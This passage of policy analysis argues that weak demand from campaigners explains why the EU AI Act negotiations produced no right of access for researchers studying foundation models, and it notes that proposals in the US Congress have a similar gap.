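**Weak demand** seems the most convincing of the undocumented explanations. AlgorithmWatch's request for researcher access was one of dozens in an eight-page paper that also covered copyright, workers' rights and environmental damage. The Ada Lovelace Institute also had a long list of requests. When the negotiations became difficult, campaigners had to defend having any rules for foundation models at all, and a right for researchers was easy to give up, while companies could concentrate on the few duties that would cost them most.

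Weak demand would also explain why the record contains no debate about a right for researchers. Neither the Council nor the Parliament included one in its negotiating position, so nobody had to argue against it. The situation in Congress is much the same. Supporters of researcher access have a bill for platform data, but the main proposals on frontier models contain no equivalent provision to defend or remove.
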